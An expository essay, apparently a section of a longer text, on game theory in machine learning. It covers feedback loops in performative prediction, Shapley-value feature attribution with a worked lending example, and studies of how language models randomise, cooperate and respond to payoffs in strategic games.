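If people respond too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining can diverge. Suppose a navigation app predicts a journey time, and for each extra minute it predicts, enough drivers avoid the road to cut the actual time by 1.5 minutes. The stable prediction is 20 minutes. If the app starts by predicting 22 minutes, the journey takes 17. The next day it predicts 17, and the journey takes 24.5.

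A stable model resembles a Nash equilibrium, since the institution and the people each respond to what the other is currently doing. An optimal model is the first move of a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the institution anticipates how people will respond to a change. The theorem doesn't require people to choose their responses, and would apply equally to a weather model whose forecasts somehow altered the weather, as long as the response was weak enough. But if the institution wants to predict how people will respond to a rule it has never tried, it needs to know what they want and what each option would require of them.

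### Dividing credit among features

A developer might want to know how much each input contributed to a model's decision to refuse a loan. The most common form of feature attribution treats the inputs as players in a cooperative game and uses the Shapley value to divide the result among them. If $v(S)$ is what a group $S$ of the $n$ players can produce, player $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

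The bracket is what the player adds on joining the group $S$, and the fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come first. Shapley showed that this is the only rule with four properties:

- The shares add up to the total that all the players produce together, beyond what an empty group produces.
- Two players who add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
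- A player who never adds anything gets nothing.
- If two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee proposed SHAP, the best-known version of the Shapley value for machine learning, in 2017. It divides the difference between the model's output for one case and its average output among the input features. An exact calculation with 20 features involves about a million groups of features, so general-purpose versions estimate the shares from a sample of groups. Faster exact methods exist for decision trees.

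Suppose a lending model gives applicants 20 points for having a steady job and another 40 if they also own a home. Owning a home without having a job earns nothing. Half the applicants have both and half have neither, so the average score is 30. An applicant with both scores 60, which leaves the 30 points above the average to divide between the two features.

The calculation needs a score for an applicant whose job is known and whose home ownership is "absent". The model can't run with an input missing, so the analyst has to supply a value. One method draws the missing feature at random from all applicants. If only the job is known, the score is then 20 or 60 with equal probability, for an average of 40. If only home ownership is known, the score is 0 or 60 with equal probability, for an average of 30. The average with neither known is also 30. The job therefore adds 10 points if it comes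 first and 30 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 20. Home ownership adds 0 points if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, so its share is 10.

Other ways of filling the gap give different answers:

| Meaning of an absent feature | Nothing known | Job only | Home only | Both | Job's share | Home's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn from all applicants | 30 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
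| Drawn from applicants who match the known feature | 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 15 |
| Set to "no" | 0 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The first method runs the model on applicants who have a home but no job, although there are none in this population. The second avoids this, but it can give credit to features that the model never uses. If the model ignored home ownership and gave 60 points for the job alone, home ownership would still get half the credit, because every homeowner in this population has a job. The third method compares the applicant with someone who has neither a home nor a job, so it divides 60 points instead of 30.

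Each method satisfies the four properties for its own payoff, so the theorem determines how to divide a payoff, but someone still has to choose the payoff. In 2020, Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi showed that the same model can therefore have many different Shapley values. The same year, Elizabeth Kumar and colleagues argued that the standard choices of payoff have mathematical problems and that Shapley values don't suit what people usually want from an explanation.

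Features also don't bargain, which removes one of the original reasons for dividing the payoff. Suppose three consultants earn 60 together, any two of them could earn the same 60, and one alone earns nothing. The Shapley value gives each of them 20, but two could leave and take 30 each, so game theorists would question whether the agreement will last. For three features with the same payoffs, this question has no meaning, because two features can't leave the model and keep the score for themselves.

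Defenders reply that the properties are useful even without agents. Shares that add up to the score are easier to check, a feature with no effect on the payoff should get no credit, and the fourth property makes the attribution for an average of several models equal to the average of their attributions. In 2020, Dominik Janzing and colleagues argued that an attribution should describe what the model does when someone sets its inputs, so the payoff should be computed by drawing the missing features independently of the known ones, as in the first row.

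The defence works if the aim is to divide credit consistently, but less well if the user wants to know what to change. In the first row, home ownership gets 10 points of credit, but an applicant who lost the home and kept the job would lose 40. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that methods of this kind, including SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at such questions for fairly rich classes of models. The user can instead run the model on the changed input, which doesn't require a game.

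### Language models and chance

Unlike input features, language models can produce different answers when given a choice. But to play an equilibrium in a game such as rock-paper-scissors, a model has to choose suitable probabilities and then play its moves with those probabilities.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight language models to output "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. When the requested probability of a "1" was 49%, the models answered "0" almost every time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a version of matching pennies, the models could work out the right mixture but didn't play it.

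The training that turns a model into an assistant probably contributes. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that tuned models were worse at sampling from a distribution than their untuned versions in every family they could compare, and that the gap widened with each stage of tuning. The tuned models could still describe the distribution accurately.

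Newer models have the same problem. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, November 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and three open models. When asked to choose between two options with unequal probabilities, Haiku and Gemini always chose the more likely option, and Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies. Showing the models their earlier choices led to regular patterns in their later ones. Asked to choose each option half the time, five of the six models switched options from one decision to the next at least 80% of the time, which would make them easy to predict.

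Foster also had the models play a game in which the row player chooses Top or Bottom and the other player chooses Left or Right. The first number in each cell is the row player's prize in dollars in one version of the game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 80, 10 | 10, 20 |
| Bottom | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

At equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time, because only an even mixture leaves the column player indifferent. This stays true if the 80 changes to 20 or 40, but the column player's probability of Left changes. It is one eighth when the prize is 80 and one half when it is 20. A player's mixture at equilibrium therefore depends on the opponent's prizes.

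With reasoning turned on, all six models chose Top in at least 95% of replies when the prize was 80. People did so 96% of the time in a 2001 experiment by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt. A column player who expects Top will choose Right, so the row player gets $10 instead of the $18.75 average from equilibrium play. The models often calculated the equilibrium correctly and then gave reasons for a single move. One model wrote that it would toss a coin at equilibrium, but that it had to pick one option.

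Access to a random-number generator cut the models' average error in following stated probabilities from between 15 and 19 percentage points to 3 or less. In the game, however, the models had to decide whether to use it. Haiku did so almost every time, and an opponent could not reliably profit from its remaining errors or from Luna's. The other four models remained exploitable, by between 4% and 14% of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Gemma 4 used the generator in 98% of decisions when the large prize was 20, but in only 7% when it was 40 or 80.

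Stronger models can still do well in games that call for randomising. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new two-player betting games and solved 27 of them. Five frontier models broke even against equilibrium opponents, and 99.1% of GPT-6 Astra's choices were best responses to equilibrium play. Yet the strongest models almost always gave the same answer in the same situation.

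Breaking even against an equilibrium opponent is a weak test of randomising, because a player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors also breaks even. Shadarevian and colleagues therefore estimated how much an opponent could gain from a predictable move if the model's other moves were at equilibrium. For the top models, the gain was only about 0.06 chips a deal. An opponent who had studied all of a model's habits might gain more.

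### Wording, scale and character

Game theory predicts that some changes to a game make no difference. For example, if all the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma are multiplied by ten, defecting is still better against either move, and the other incentives stay the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 10,000 ten-round games, with the penalties multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000.

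| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The models also changed in different directions, so the average across them describes none of them well. At the two smallest scales, all five cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. This may be because the prompts described a criminal interrogation, where "cooperative" might suggest helping the police. But that wouldn't explain why Claude and Gemini did the opposite at larger scales.

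Changes to the prompt can also alter how a model plays. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that, in games about sharing a resource or contributing to a common fund, a model could strongly favour a suggested default under one wording and almost ignore it after a trivial rephrasing. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models worked examples cut their success rate on two-by-two games from 34% to 10%.

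Models still differ consistently when given the same prompts. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models played 38 games. They were similar at coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's four largest models were within 2.5 points of one another. *Not a Monolith* (2026) likewise finds that a model's developer matters more than its country, since Chinese laboratories' models differ from one another.

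These differences don't always last from one generation to the next. In tournaments with older models, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, described Google's models as ruthless and OpenAI's as highly cooperative. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models had since fallen from 50% to 1.5%, while Google's had risen from 8% to 57%. The cooperation rate for GPT-5.4, a larger model, was again close to half, at 48%. When a company replaces its model with a newer one, the new model may therefore play differently.

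The last round of a repeated game is revealing because nobody can retaliate afterwards. In Affonso's experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in the last round 57% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games until the ninth round and never in the tenth. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that, with generous partners, Claude 4.6 Sonnet always cooperated in the last round and GPT-5.2 always defected. In earlier rounds, all the models in that experiment cooperated much more with generous partners (about 91% of the time) than with extortionate ones (about 18%).

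Comparisons with people also depend on the prompt. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found no model whose cooperation rate in the prisoner's dilemma was in the human range of 20% to 50%, but several models in Affonso's experiments had rates in that range.

### Responding to payoffs

Language models respond to strategic information. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that cooperation among four different models in a four-player stag hunt rose from 0% to 96.7% when they could send a one-word message. When Shadarevian and colleagues gave models the full strategy of a programmed opponent, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came very close to the best possible response.

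Language models are less reliable when they have to work out the opponent's strategy for themselves. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) had people and six models, including o1 and DeepSeek-R1, play a variant of rock-paper-scissors against simple programs. One program repeated its move after a loss and switched to a weaker move after a win. On average, people finished about six wins ahead of it, while the models finished about six behind. Against a second program, the models did better than people.

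A payoff in a prompt is also only a description. The model receives no money, and its weights stay the same whatever the outcome. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, therefore tested whether outcomes that models appear to prefer would motivate them. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving people from one country or from another, and found that each model ranked the outcomes consistently. They then set writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won a competition.

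Judges preferred the work done for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the models were explicitly asked for more effort, judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. The models could therefore improve their writing, but the promised outcome didn't lead them to.

Similar choices can also arise in different ways inside the models. Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, recorded the internal activity of four open models as they played all 144 basic types of two-by-two game. In each model, they could detect from this activity which action the payoffs favoured. Two versions of Qwen2.5, one tuned to follow instructions and one not, made almost the same choices, but the strength of this signal improved predictions based on the payoffs only in the tuned version. This suggests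 that the two versions might behave differently in a game that is new to both. It doesn't settle whether either version is a player, since game theory makes no assumption about how players decide.

### A test for players

For the purpose of prediction, something is a player if it responds to incentives and could have done otherwise. It responds to incentives if, when the payoffs change, its behaviour tends to shift towards actions that now have higher payoffs. It could have done otherwise if it had another action available and nobody else's procedure had already determined which one it would take.

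An experimenter can check the first condition with two tests, changing a payoff that should affect behaviour and then making a change that shouldn't. People pass the first test when they alter their scores in response to a published threshold. Language models pass it when they defect against extortionate partners or exploit a disclosed strategy. They do badly on the second test, because multiplying every penalty by the same number changes their behaviour. People aren't perfectly consistent either, but Han and colleagues note that changes of scale usually affect them only modestly.

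A GAN's discriminator meets the first condition during training, since each step raises its payoff. It fails the second, because the developer's procedure determines every step. Input features fail both. The test therefore separates uses that share the same mathematics:

| Shared mathematics | With a player who can deviate | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max problem | A poker opponent looking for weaknesses | A discriminator during training |
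| One side commits and the other best responds | Applicants who see a pass mark | The search for a worst-case input in adversarial training |
| Shapley value | Hospitals deciding whether to share their data | The input features of a model |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Agents that belong to competing companies | Two policies in one developer's simulation |

For entries in the middle column, a designer has to ask what the player wants and what else it could do, because the answers determine what happens when the rules change. For entries in the last column, the designer can change the procedure without asking these questions.

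When a language model is deployed, it is often more useful to treat its owner as the player. The owner gains or loses money, and can rewrite the prompt, supply a random-number generator or switch to another model. Foster suggests that owners who know the right mixture should specify it and provide the generator, instead of leaving both to the model. A rival can respond by studying patterns in the model's choices, and since many companies may use the same model, what the rival learns from one could work against the others.
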